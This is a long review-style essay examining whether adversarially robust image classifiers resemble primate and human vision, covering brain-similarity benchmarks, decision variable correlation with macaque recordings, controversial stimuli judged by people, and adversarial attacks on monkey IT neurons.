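Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust networks process texture more like people do and also rely more on shape. These claims seem contradictory because researchers usually treat relying on texture as the alternative to relying on shape.

The V2 benchmark measures how well a network's features predict the responses of V2 neurons to images of textures. A high score doesn't show what the network relies on when it names an object. A network could represent textures much as V2 does and still recognise a cat by its outline.

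The engineering benchmarks test reliance on shape over texture more directly, using images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. For a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the correct answer is "cat". Scores on these tests were among the engineering scores most strongly correlated with robust accuracy at the largest epsilon, which supports the claim about shape. Yet the February 2025 version states in its conclusion that the best predictors assess a "preference for texture information over shape", the opposite of what earns a high score on these tests. The later version's account is more consistent.

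Evidence from the behavioural group is weaker. Some of its benchmarks use silhouettes with their parts inverted or pulled apart, which are harder for people to recognise. Networks often recognise these better than people do, presumably because they depend less on the overall arrangement. Hoak and colleagues found that networks with more human-like difficulties tended to be more robust, and they infer that recognising objects without their overall structure harms robustness. But the strong positive correlations in this group appeared at low epsilon, and behavioural benchmarks often had negative correlations at the two higher epsilon values. The inference is also still a hypothesis, because they did not change how much a network relies on structure and then attack it.

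### Why the robust networks cluster together

Hoak and colleagues also compared the networks' full sets of benchmark scores using t-SNE, a method that draws data with many dimensions as a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. Networks that did badly under the weakest attack were scattered widely across the map, while the robust ones formed a tight, separate group. Hoak and colleagues take this to mean that networks can be vulnerable in many ways, but that robustness is associated with a specific kind of alignment, which engineers could aim for.

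Shared training is a simpler explanation. Of the 118 networks in the earlier version, six have "robust" in their names: four versions of ResNet-50 and two of EfficientNet-B1. Networks with the same design and similar training should have similar scores on many benchmarks. Adversarial training can also make different designs more alike. According to *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training* (2023), it affects reliance on shape and texture similarly for two common kinds of attack, and effects seen in ResNet-50 also appear in other convolutional networks and in transformers. The robust networks may therefore share a profile because adversarial training produced both the profile and the robustness.

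The map can't show how distinct the group is, either. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same clear clusters can appear on a t-SNE map whether the clusters in the original data are strong or extremely weak, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between networks in the same group and 4 between networks in different groups. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so the groups are barely separated, but t-SNE can draw the same picture. Adding a constant also preserves the order of the distances, so the robust networks may well be one another's nearest neighbours, but the size of the gap around them on the map is weak evidence of how much they differ from the other networks.

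A better test would include networks that became robust in other ways, such as by training to match IT recordings or human fMRI responses. If these networks had the same profile as the adversarially trained ones, that would be evidence that the profile is linked to robustness and not only to adversarial training.

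## Brain similarity and the recognition of sketches, cartoons and other unfamiliar images

Sketches, cartoons and paintings differ from photographs in many ways, but unlike adversarial images, they aren't designed to fool a network. A brain similarity score might therefore predict how well a network recognises them even if it is a poor predictor of robust accuracy. Three studies since 2024 have tested this. One found a moderate correlation, one found none, and one found that the result depends on which images people viewed in the scanner.

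### One decoder, thirteen styles of picture

I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024), who found a moderate correlation in *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, first asked whether a simple decoder could use macaque IT activity to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style. If it couldn't, some more sophisticated process after IT must be responsible for that ability.

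They recorded from IT in two macaques, using pictures of ten kinds of object in thirteen styles. The base style was a computer-generated object on a natural background, like the pictures used to collect Brain-Score's original V4 and IT data. The other twelve included silhouettes, outlines, line drawings, cartoons, mosaics, paintings and ordinary photographs. Several of these styles came from *Can deep neural networks rival human ability to generalize* (2018), which had found that networks often matched or beat people on blurred or shuffled images.

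The decoder computed a weighted sum of the IT responses for each kind of object. The researchers fitted the weights on the base style only, then reused them on the other styles. For each picture, the decoder chose between the correct object and one wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

*Primate Inferotemporal Cortex Neurons Generalize Better to Novel Image Distributions*, a 2022 workshop poster from the same group (I Gusti Bagus, Marques and colleagues), reported results for 71 recording sites. The decoder got 73 per cent right in the base style and averaged 68 per cent in the others. The group then built decoders on units from the last layer before classification in several networks, using as many units as it needed to reach the same 73 per cent. These decoders averaged 60 per cent in the other styles. Accuracy above chance therefore fell from 23 points to 18 for IT and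 to 10 for the networks. Because both started from the same accuracy, this is good evidence that IT responses carry over to new styles better than those networks' features do.

The claim that IT is good enough to explain human performance is less secure. In 2024 the group estimated that a decoder would match people on unfamiliar styles with about 800 recording sites and 1,000 training pictures. The decoders in their plots were trained on at most 90 pictures, so the estimate is a long extrapolation. The group also left out styles that had no human data or where the fitted curve overestimated the measured accuracy.

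They next ran the same test on 155 networks from the Brain-Score library, fitting a decoder to whichever layer stood for IT. Linear predictivity for IT correlated at 0.46 with average accuracy on the twelve other styles, so it explained about a fifth of the variance. The curve they fitted was

accuracy = 0.51 × e^(0.26 × IT score)

The IT scores in the plot run from about 0.1 to 0.6, and over that range the curve shows a typical network's accuracy rising from 52 to 60 per cent. Some of the low accuracy comes from the test, since a decoder with 71 real IT sites reached only 68 per cent. But the correlation still describes small differences between networks that were mostly not far above chance.

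### Accounting for ordinary accuracy

Networks that recognise objects well in photographs usually recognise them better in other kinds of picture too. Brain similarity also tends to rise with accuracy on photographs, at least up to a point. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* that networks with better "generalization" predicted human fMRI responses better, but they measured generalization as accuracy on ImageNet, which contains the kind of images most of their networks had trained on. Gokce and colleagues saw the same trend in networks trained on ImageNet and on Ecoset, another photograph collection.

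Ordinary accuracy could therefore produce the whole correlation. For example, if the IT score correlates at 0.6 with ordinary accuracy, and ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.8 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, then the IT score will correlate with accuracy on unfamiliar styles at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, even if the two have no other connection. This is slightly more than the 0.46 that I Gusti Bagus and colleagues found. In 2022 they matched the base-style accuracy of IT and the networks, but they report no such correction for the 155 networks.

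Effective robustness is a measure designed to deal with this problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it after testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Among 78 networks with no special training for robustness, accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The researchers fitted a straight line to this relationship after converting each accuracy *a* to log[a / (1 − a)], which spreads out values near 0 and 1. They then defined

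effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

In one example, a network's accuracy falls from 80 per cent on familiar images to 75 on new ones, and another's falls from 90 to 76. If ordinary networks starting at 80 and 90 per cent typically reach 69 and 83, the first network has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second has −7, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new images.

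Few networks scored well on this measure. Taori and colleagues found that techniques for resisting artificial changes, such as added noise, usually gave little protection against natural differences between photograph collections. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several kinds of natural change, and it didn't always help. The measure depends on which images count as familiar, so it is hard to compare networks with different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) discusses this problem.

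Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, studied 70 networks, all trained on ImageNet. They measured each network's effective robustness on several sets of unfamiliar images. They also used RSA to compare the networks with human fMRI responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT, once for natural pictures and once for synthetic ones.

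In V1 and V2, networks that coped better with changes of texture matched the brain better, whether the fMRI data came from natural or synthetic pictures. In V4 and IT, effective robustness correlated with brain similarity only when the data came from synthetic pictures. So once ordinary accuracy was accounted for, a standard IT score based on natural images no longer predicted how well a network handled unfamiliar ones. The conference abstract reporting these results gives no correlation coefficients, so the links could be weak. With several benchmarks, four brain areas and two kinds of picture, some of the many comparisons could also be positive by chance.

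### Similarity scores on unfamiliar images

The synthetic pictures matter because a brain similarity score is measured on a particular set of images. Researchers normally fit a linear predictor on some pictures and test it on others of the same kind. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, tested whether the predictions also hold for pictures of a different kind.

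The recordings came from V4 in three macaques. The natural set contained 640 greyscale pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The synthetic set contained abstract patterns of curves and textures, with no recognisable objects. An earlier research group had designed these patterns with a model based on AlexNet, choosing ones that should make a particular neuron respond strongly, in some cases while keeping its neighbours' responses weak.

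Ren and Bashivan fitted the weights on natural pictures and predicted the responses to both sets. These are the results for a ResNet50:

| Correlation between predicted and recorded responses | Natural pictures | Synthetic patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 85% of recording sites | 38% |
| Below 0.4 | None | 40% |

Fitting the weights on synthetic patterns instead improved predictions for those patterns, but the same weights almost completely failed to predict responses to natural pictures. The network's features could reproduce V4 responses to either set, but no single weighted sum of them worked for both. A high score on natural pictures can therefore depend on a combination of features that happens to work for those pictures but that V4 does not use.

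Much milder changes can have the same effect. Madan, Xiao and Cao (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded IT responses to 8,233 natural photographs in seven monkeys. They divided the photographs by properties such as contrast, hue or saturation, then fitted models on one range and tested them on another. In the worst case, the models' predictive performance fell to 20 per cent of its usual level. The drop was larger when the test photographs were further from the fitting photographs in the internal representation of an ordinary object classifier.

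Ren and Bashivan also compared V4 scores with recognition accuracy in 33 networks. They used ImageNet and four harder collections: sketches, artistic renditions such as paintings and embroidery, corrupted photographs, and natural photographs selected because a ResNet50 misclassifies them. Accuracy on these collections didn't correlate significantly with V4 predictivity for either natural or synthetic pictures. Networks whose accuracy fell less on unfamiliar images did not show a smaller drop in predictivity on synthetic patterns.

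Robustness to PGD attacks was the exception. Networks with higher robust accuracy better predicted V4 responses to natural pictures, mainly when the attacks had a small epsilon. Robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with how well networks predicted responses to synthetic patterns, but the five best predictors of those responses were all adversarially trained.

These two results are compatible because adversarial training improves the match to V4 only up to a point. Ren and Bashivan compared versions of ResNet50 trained against attacks of different strengths and found that the match to V4 was best at intermediate strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually keeps raising robust accuracy at large epsilon, even after the match to V4 has begun to fall. A correlation coefficient measures a steady rise or fall, so it can miss a relationship that rises and then falls.

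### Why the three studies disagree

| | I Gusti Bagus and colleagues (2024) | Ren and Bashivan | Choksi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Macaque IT, electrodes | Macaque V4, electrodes | Human V1, V2, V4 and IT, fMRI |
| Similarity measure | Linear predictivity | Linear predictivity | RSA |
| Pictures in the recordings | Natural-looking | Natural-looking and synthetic | Natural and synthetic |
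| Networks compared | 155 | 33 | 70 |
| Recognition test | New decoder, choice of two objects | The network's own classifier | Several sets of unfamiliar images |
| Correction for ordinary accuracy | None reported | None for the main correlations | Effective robustness |
| Link with unfamiliar images | r = 0.46 | None significant | V1 and V2: for texture changes; V4 and IT: with synthetic pictures only |

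Some of the disagreement comes from the number of networks tested. If the true correlation were 0.46, a study of 33 networks would have roughly a 78 per cent chance of finding it significant. If it were 0.3, the chance would be only about 40 per cent. Ren and Bashivan came closest to a significant result with ImageNet accuracy and synthetic patterns, where the p-value of 0.07 implies a correlation of about 0.32 for 33 networks. That is close to the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the result from 155 networks, which runs from about 0.33 to 0.58 if the networks are independent, so the two studies conflict less than the difference in significance suggests.

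The choice of networks probably matters more than the number. Twelve of the 33 are adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. Adversarial training tends to improve the match to V4, but training against strong attacks also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Others among the 33 were trained on 400 million captioned images or 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Taori and colleagues found that large and varied training data helped most with unfamiliar photographs, but these networks predicted V4 worse than similarly designed networks trained on ImageNet. Both groups could hide an upward trend among the other networks.

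The Brain-Score library may have the opposite problem, because it contains some networks trained on only a few images per category. If the 155 networks included these, they would have made the correlation stronger.

The recognition tests also measure different things. I Gusti Bagus and colleagues replaced the network's classifier with their own decoder, attached to the same layer they scored against IT. They fitted the decoder on the same kind of picture that Brain-Score uses for its IT recordings, so a layer with good features for those pictures has an advantage on both measures. Ren and Bashivan used each network's finished classifier, which can generalise badly even if an earlier layer resembles the brain.

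That decoder test also uses "unfamiliar" in a different sense, to mean new to the decoder. The decoder has seen only computer-generated objects, so colour photographs count as one of the twelve new styles, even though most of the networks had trained on more than a million photographs. The average over the twelve styles therefore partly measures how well most of the networks handle the kind of image they were trained on.

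Brain area is a less convincing explanation. Choksi and colleagues found no link with natural pictures in IT either, even though IT groups objects by category more than V4 does and so might be the only one of the two whose scores predict the recognition of cartoons. Their result would be expected if ordinary accuracy were behind the correlation of 0.46, but it isn't conclusive, because they also used a different species, recording method and similarity measure. The accuracy explanation would be easy to check by measuring how accurate each of the 155 decoders is on new pictures in the base style, then testing whether the IT score still predicts accuracy on the other twelve styles.

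Choksi and colleagues may have found a link in higher areas only in recordings made with synthetic images because networks score too similarly on natural ones for a correlation to show up, as they did on natural videos in *Only Brains Align with Brains*. In Ren and Bashivan's data, V4 scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural pictures and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic patterns, which leaves more room for differences between networks. But their study found no link with recognition even with synthetic patterns, so a wider spread of scores is not enough to reveal one. They didn't use effective robustness, and applying it to their 33 networks would show whether a link appears with that measure.

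### Training a network to match IT

I Gusti Bagus and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy on unfamiliar styles by raising IT similarity. They fine-tuned CORnet-S to match macaque IT recordings, using the same kind of combined loss as Dapello and colleagues. Both IT similarity and accuracy on the other twelve styles rose during training, with a correlation of 0.67 between them. When they continued training the network on ImageNet alone, neither changed.

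The correlation of 0.67 isn't comparable to the 0.46 across networks. The 0.67 comes from following a network through its training, and any two quantities that both rise over the same period will correlate. It also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. The labelled values on this experiment's plots all lie between 0.52 and 0.60, which suggests a gain of a few percentage points at most, starting only slightly above chance.

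The comparison with ImageNet training rules out extra practice at classification as the cause. But I Gusti Bagus and colleagues report no control with a shuffled or artificial target, so their results can't show that the network needed brain recordings.

The test also used the same ten kinds of object in every style. If the training recordings covered those ten kinds too, the benefit may be limited to them, as it was in the adversarial experiments.

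Larger networks may benefit less from training on brain recordings. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned several to predict the recorded responses directly, instead of using CKA. For a small vision transformer, the average brain similarity score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. A large transformer improved slightly more, from 0.539 to 0.547. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, improved little and got worse on some data sets.

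The experiment didn't include sketches or cartoons, but the curve from the 155 networks gives a rough idea of what to expect. If that curve described cause and effect, and if the two brain similarity scores were on the same scale, a rise of 0.006 would improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles by about 0.1 percentage points. The small transformer's score rose by that amount, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.4 percentage points.

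## Robust networks compared with monkey and human category decisions

Brain similarity scores and robust accuracy are averages over many images, and neither shows whether a network and an animal would make the same choice about a particular image. A network can match IT partly because it represents an object's position and size, which don't help decide whether the object is a car or a boat. It can also resist attacks while confusing cars with boats in ways that no monkey or person would. Two recent studies compared networks' category decisions image by image, one with decisions decoded from macaque recordings and the other with people's choices.

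### How decision variable correlation works

Decision variable correlation (DVC) measures whether two observers lean towards one category or another on the same images. An observer can be a brain or a network. Qian, Geisler and Wei developed the version for internal activity in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They used recordings from two macaques, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each, and 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For the networks, they took the last layer before the output. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, the calculation has five steps:

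1. Reduce each observer's activity to 25 numbers per image with principal component analysis. Some layers have millions of units, and with only 800 images per pair, many different directions would separate the categories equally well by luck.
2. Find the direction in this smaller space that best separates cars from boats. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction in which the two category averages are furthest apart relative to the spread within each category.
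3. Project each image onto that direction to get its decision variable. An obvious car might get a large positive value, an obvious boat a large negative one, and a doubtful picture a value near zero.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the cars alone, then across the boats alone. Across all the images together, any two observers that could tell cars from boats would correlate strongly.
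5. Correct for noise, then average over both categories and all the pairs.

For the noise correction, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and decode a decision variable from each half. Let r_cross be the (geometric) average correlation between a half of observer A and a half of observer B. Let r_A and r_B be the correlations between the two halves of the same observer. Then

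DVC = r_cross / √(r_A × r_B)

If r_cross is 0.2, r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 0.8, the DVC is 0.2 / √0.4, or about 0.32.

Two observers can name every picture correctly and still have a DVC of −1. Suppose both correctly call five pictures cars, but one gives them the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that the most obvious car for one is the most doubtful for the other.

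### Monkeys, ordinary networks and robust networks

| Comparison | DVC |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 on average |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 on average |
| 13 networks trained on larger data sets with the monkeys | 0.24 on average |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 on average |

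Adversarial training made networks much more similar to one another, but no more similar to the monkeys. Despite their different architectures, the robust networks resembled one another more closely than the two monkeys resembled each other.

This is consistent with the earlier evidence that adversarial training improves linear predictivity for V1 and, up to a point, V4. A network can learn features that help predict neural responses but have little effect on how strongly it favours "car" over "boat", and such features also have little effect on DVC.

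Among the 43 ordinary networks, DVC with the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose (correlation −0.70). Recordings from a monkey in another experiment gave a correlation of −0.84 across a smaller set of networks. The robust networks averaged only about 70 per cent accuracy on clean images. On that trend, ordinary networks at that level would have a DVC of about 0.32, so the robust networks' 0.27 is low. However, several of the robust networks use recent designs, such as Swin and ConvNeXt, whose ordinary versions are more than 80 per cent accurate and so probably have low DVCs too. Comparing each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design would be fairer.

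The gap between networks and monkeys is also less certain than the table suggests. The 0.57 comes from one pair of monkeys and combines DVCs of 0.63 in V4 and 0.41 in IT. Researchers usually treat a network's last layers as the counterpart of IT, so a comparison with IT alone might show a smaller gap.

The pictures were also fairly easy. Qian and colleagues treated the raw pixel values as an observer and found DVCs of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys, more than half the networks' average. Perhaps more accurate networks have lower DVCs because they discard more of the pixel-level information that V4 retains. One could test this by removing the part of each decision variable that the pixels predict and checking whether the negative trend remains.

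Error consistency, the chance-corrected agreement on which images two observers get wrong, gave similar results on these recordings. With the same kind of decoder for every observer, it averaged 0.13 between networks and monkeys, compared with 0.22 between the monkeys. But error consistency depends on accuracy. If two observers' accuracies differ by d, it cannot exceed

(1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

An accuracy gap of 30 percentage points limits error consistency to 0.49 / 1.09, or about 0.45. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between networks and people, and unequal accuracy may partly explain why they are low. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for error consistency and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to resolve differences between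 models.

### More accurate networks predict IT less well

Linear predictivity also falls as accuracy rises among networks that are already fairly accurate. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), tested 135 networks on IT recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys fixated on different points in each photograph, so the researchers could map which parts of the photograph made the neurons respond. The more accurate networks tended to predict these responses less well. For example, a network with 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted them no better than one with 74.3 per cent.

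Training had made fifteen of the networks robust to noise or adversarial images, but this did not change the trend. Both the most accurate networks and robust ones often responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded mostly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces.

The recordings came from parts of IT that specialise in faces, and each monkey saw only 14 photographs. But Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in three IT data sets from Brain-Score, which used many more images. In their 2025 paper, they estimated that improvement turned to decline at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet for Brain-Score's IT data.

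The 2025 paper also reports a benefit of adversarial training. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet50 matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variance. So adversarial training can make a network rely more on the parts of an image that people consider important without improving its predictions of IT.

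In 2023 the group trained six networks to classify ImageNet photographs while matching the human maps, a method they call the neural harmonizer. These networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the other networks. The 2025 paper reports that the method also made networks' sensitivity to adversarial attacks more human-like. One kind of training can evidently improve both the match to IT and the response to attacks, but here the training target came from human judgements, not brain recordings.

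### Do robust networks converge?

The DVC of 0.69 between robust networks fits an earlier report by Jones and colleagues, in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that different architectures trained on CIFAR-10 tended to ignore the same changes to an image after adversarial training. If all robust networks were nearly the same, researchers could study one and apply what they learned to the rest.

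*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared convolutional networks trained against attacks of several strengths. On ImageNet, the networks' internal representations became more alike as robustness increased, according to CKA and three other measures. But this trend did not hold consistently on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

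Even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, pairs of networks gave the same label less often as robustness increased. Some loss of agreement is unsurprising, because robust networks are less accurate on these photographs and two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. But Klabunde and colleagues calculated that, even with the differences in accuracy, the networks could have agreed much more often than they did.

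The disagreement came mainly from the networks' final classification layers. The researchers replaced these layers with new ones, all trained in the same simple way. The new versions were less accurate, but they agreed with one another more often than the original robust networks or ordinary networks did.

Robust networks can have a high DVC with one another and still give different answers, because DVC discards each network's own classifier and fits a new readout. It measures whether the same decisions are available in the networks' representations. The answers a network gives depend on the classifier it learned in training.

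### Images that divide two robust classifiers

The second image-by-image study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), compared the answers of the networks' own classifiers with people's. It used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four are robust by current standards, with 42 to 62 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 4/255.

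If two classifiers give the same answer to nearly every photograph, photographs reveal little about which is more like a person. Reznik and colleagues therefore made images on which two classifiers confidently disagree, known as controversial stimuli. They assigned a different category to each classifier, say "lion" to ResNet-101 and "race car" to Swin-L, and searched for an image x that minimised

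−log p₁(lion | x) − log p₂(race car | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that ResNet-101 and Swin-L give to their assigned categories. If both probabilities are 0.9, the total is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.05, it is about 3. The search therefore favours images that convince both classifiers at once.

The search adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, instead of changing pixels directly. The results therefore contained object-like shapes rather than static. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the better ones for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

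There were six pairs of classifiers and 56 ways to assign two of eight categories to each pair. Keeping the three best images for each combination gave 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence, with ten people judging each image.

| Who or what predicted people's choices | Images | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
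| Each of the four classifiers | Made against that classifier | 48.6–51.3 |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made against two of the others | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All | 67.3 on average |
| Another participant | All | 81.3 on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9 |

Each classifier predicted people's choices no better than chance on images made against it. Inconsistent human answers can't explain this, because the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice on the same images 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers were still near chance on images that all ten people put in the same category and on choices that people marked as certain.

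A measure that also included confidence gave slightly more favourable results. On this measure, which ranges from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relationship, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15. Both scores were significantly above zero, but the transformers' scores were not.

### Did the selection of images decide the result?

The poor results were partly inevitable because these images were built to make classifiers disagree. Each image divides two classifiers, so any choice a person makes agrees with exactly one of them. The four classifiers' agreement with people on the images made against them must therefore average 50 per cent.

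But a classifier could have scored well above or below 50 per cent. If ResNet-101 categorised images as people do, an image it classified as a lion would usually look like a lion to people too, and they would choose its label over Swin-L's. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with about as much disagreement as real people showed. That classifier then scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent on images made to pit it against another classifier, so the other three would have had to average about 38 per cent. The real scores were nearly even, so none of the four classifiers matched people much better than the others.

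When the search had targeted two other classifiers, agreement rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent, so much of the near-chance result reflects peculiarities of individual classifiers that the search had exploited. Agreement was still well below the human level. The 17 further classifiers, which had no part in making or choosing the images, agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did.

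Those 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. This supports Klabunde and colleagues' finding that robust networks do not converge on the same answers.

One form of the selection objection remains, because the images were chosen to divide robust classifiers and no comparable search was run for images that divide people. If images could be optimised against one person's visual system, that person might also disagree with everyone else. Images that divide two robust classifiers may also be unusually hard for robust classifiers in general, including the other 17. The 14-point gap is good evidence that robust networks and people have different category boundaries, but it doesn't show how often they would classify everyday photographs differently.

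The limits of adversarial training may explain the gap. The attacked images stay within a few pixel steps of a training photograph. An image with features of both a lion and a race car is usually much further from any photograph, so the training doesn't directly teach the network how to classify it.

### Using one property to estimate the other

A network's robustness is therefore a poor guide to how closely its decisions match those of monkeys or people. Among the 17 further classifiers, accuracy under PGD attack did not correlate significantly with how well the networks agreed with humans. But with so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would be significant, and all 17 were already robust.

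Reznik and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, so their results also don't show whether adversarial training somewhat improves agreement with people. They cite earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) that suggests it does. In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

Similarity to monkeys doesn't predict robustness any better. The ordinary networks had a slightly higher average DVC with the monkeys than the robust networks did, even though ordinary networks typically fail on nearly every image attacked at an epsilon of 4/255.

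A standard brain similarity score can fail to reflect an advantage of robust networks. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 predicted IT responses almost equally well, but images designed with the robust one controlled the neurons far more precisely.

Anyone who needs a network to be both robust and human-like has to test for both. The test of human-likeness should include images made against the network being tested, because the four classifiers' agreement with people was 13 to 23 percentage points higher on images made against other networks than on images made against the classifier itself.

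## Small image changes that similarity scores do not detect

A network can get a perfect brain similarity score and still be easy to fool with small image changes. The score is an average over the images shown during the brain recordings, and those images rarely include the worst cases that determine robust accuracy.

For a minimal example, describe each image by three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Let f stand for the brain's response and g for the network's:

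f = (x₁, x₂)

g = (x₁, x₂ + 100x₃)

If x₃ is 0 in every test image, the two systems give identical responses to all of them, so RSA, CKA and linear predictivity all equal 1. But if an attacker changes x₃ by 0.01, g changes by 1 while f stays the same. Adding more test images won't expose this difference if x₃ is 0 in those too.

The problem remains if x₃ varies slightly. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 1 across the test images and x₃ varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.001, the second outputs of f and g correlate at

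1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

and noise in real recordings would easily hide so small a shortfall.

Real images leave many directions like x₃ untested. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, but 1,000 pictures can differ from their average in at most 999 independent directions. Even if a system's responses were weighted sums of the pixels, its responses to those pictures would not determine how it behaves in the other 149,529 directions. Testing with random noise doesn't help much, because a random change typically has only about 1/388 of its length (1/√150,528) along any one direction, so finding the harmful directions requires a deliberate search.

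### Attacks on neurons in a monkey's IT cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, carried out such a search on IT neurons in a live monkey. PGD needs gradients, and researchers can't compute the gradient of a real neuron. The group therefore used an adversarially trained ResNet50 as a stand-in, with an added layer that predicted the responses at 21 recording sites. Each day they repeated three steps:

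1. Run PGD on the stand-in to find, for each site, the changes to ImageNet photographs that should raise or lower its response most.
2. Show the monkey the original and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each, and count the spikes.
3. Retrain the whole stand-in on the recorded responses.

The attacks became more effective as the stand-in improved. For the smallest image changes, the shift in the neurons' responses grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

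The group defined a site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = average over images of [largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] / σ

Here r is the site's response, δ is the change to the image and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. Dividing by σ makes spikes per second comparable with the arbitrary units of an artificial network. Epsilon is the maximum Euclidean size of δ, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

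In an ordinary ResNet50, attacks changed the responses of the units just before the classifier by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive. But the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The comparison probably makes the neurons look less sensitive than they are. The attacks on IT relied on an imperfect stand-in for the neurons, so a better attack could only raise the measured sensitivity. The attacks on the networks, by contrast, had full access to the weights and kept the best of 100 attempts. Noise in the recordings could have exaggerated the shifts, but the researchers used an estimate that tends to understate them.

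The table converts epsilon into steps on the 0–255 scale, as if the change were spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image.

| Epsilon | Steps per pixel value | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | People detected the change 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | At one example site, the response to a picture from its least preferred category rose to the level for its most preferred |
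| 4 | 2.6 | The average size needed for the same effect across 17 sites |
| 10 | 6.6 | Altered non-preferred pictures drew 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the preferred categories |

The altered pictures usually didn't look like the IT neuron's preferred category, even when the neuron responded to them more strongly than it did, on average, to natural pictures of that category. An IT neuron's category preference is therefore much less stable than neuroscientists had assumed.

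### Why sensitive neurons need not make a fragile animal

Guo and colleagues called their result an apparent paradox because primate vision seems robust but the neurons behind it are easy to disturb. They suggested that either primate object recognition is less robust than it seems, or the population of IT neurons or a later brain area corrects the errors.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that this is a paradox only if IT uses a sparse code, in which a few specialised neurons represent each category. They assume the altered pictures didn't fool the monkey, and infer that category information must be spread over many neurons. Their assumption is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the monkey only had to keep its gaze fixed. They also argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

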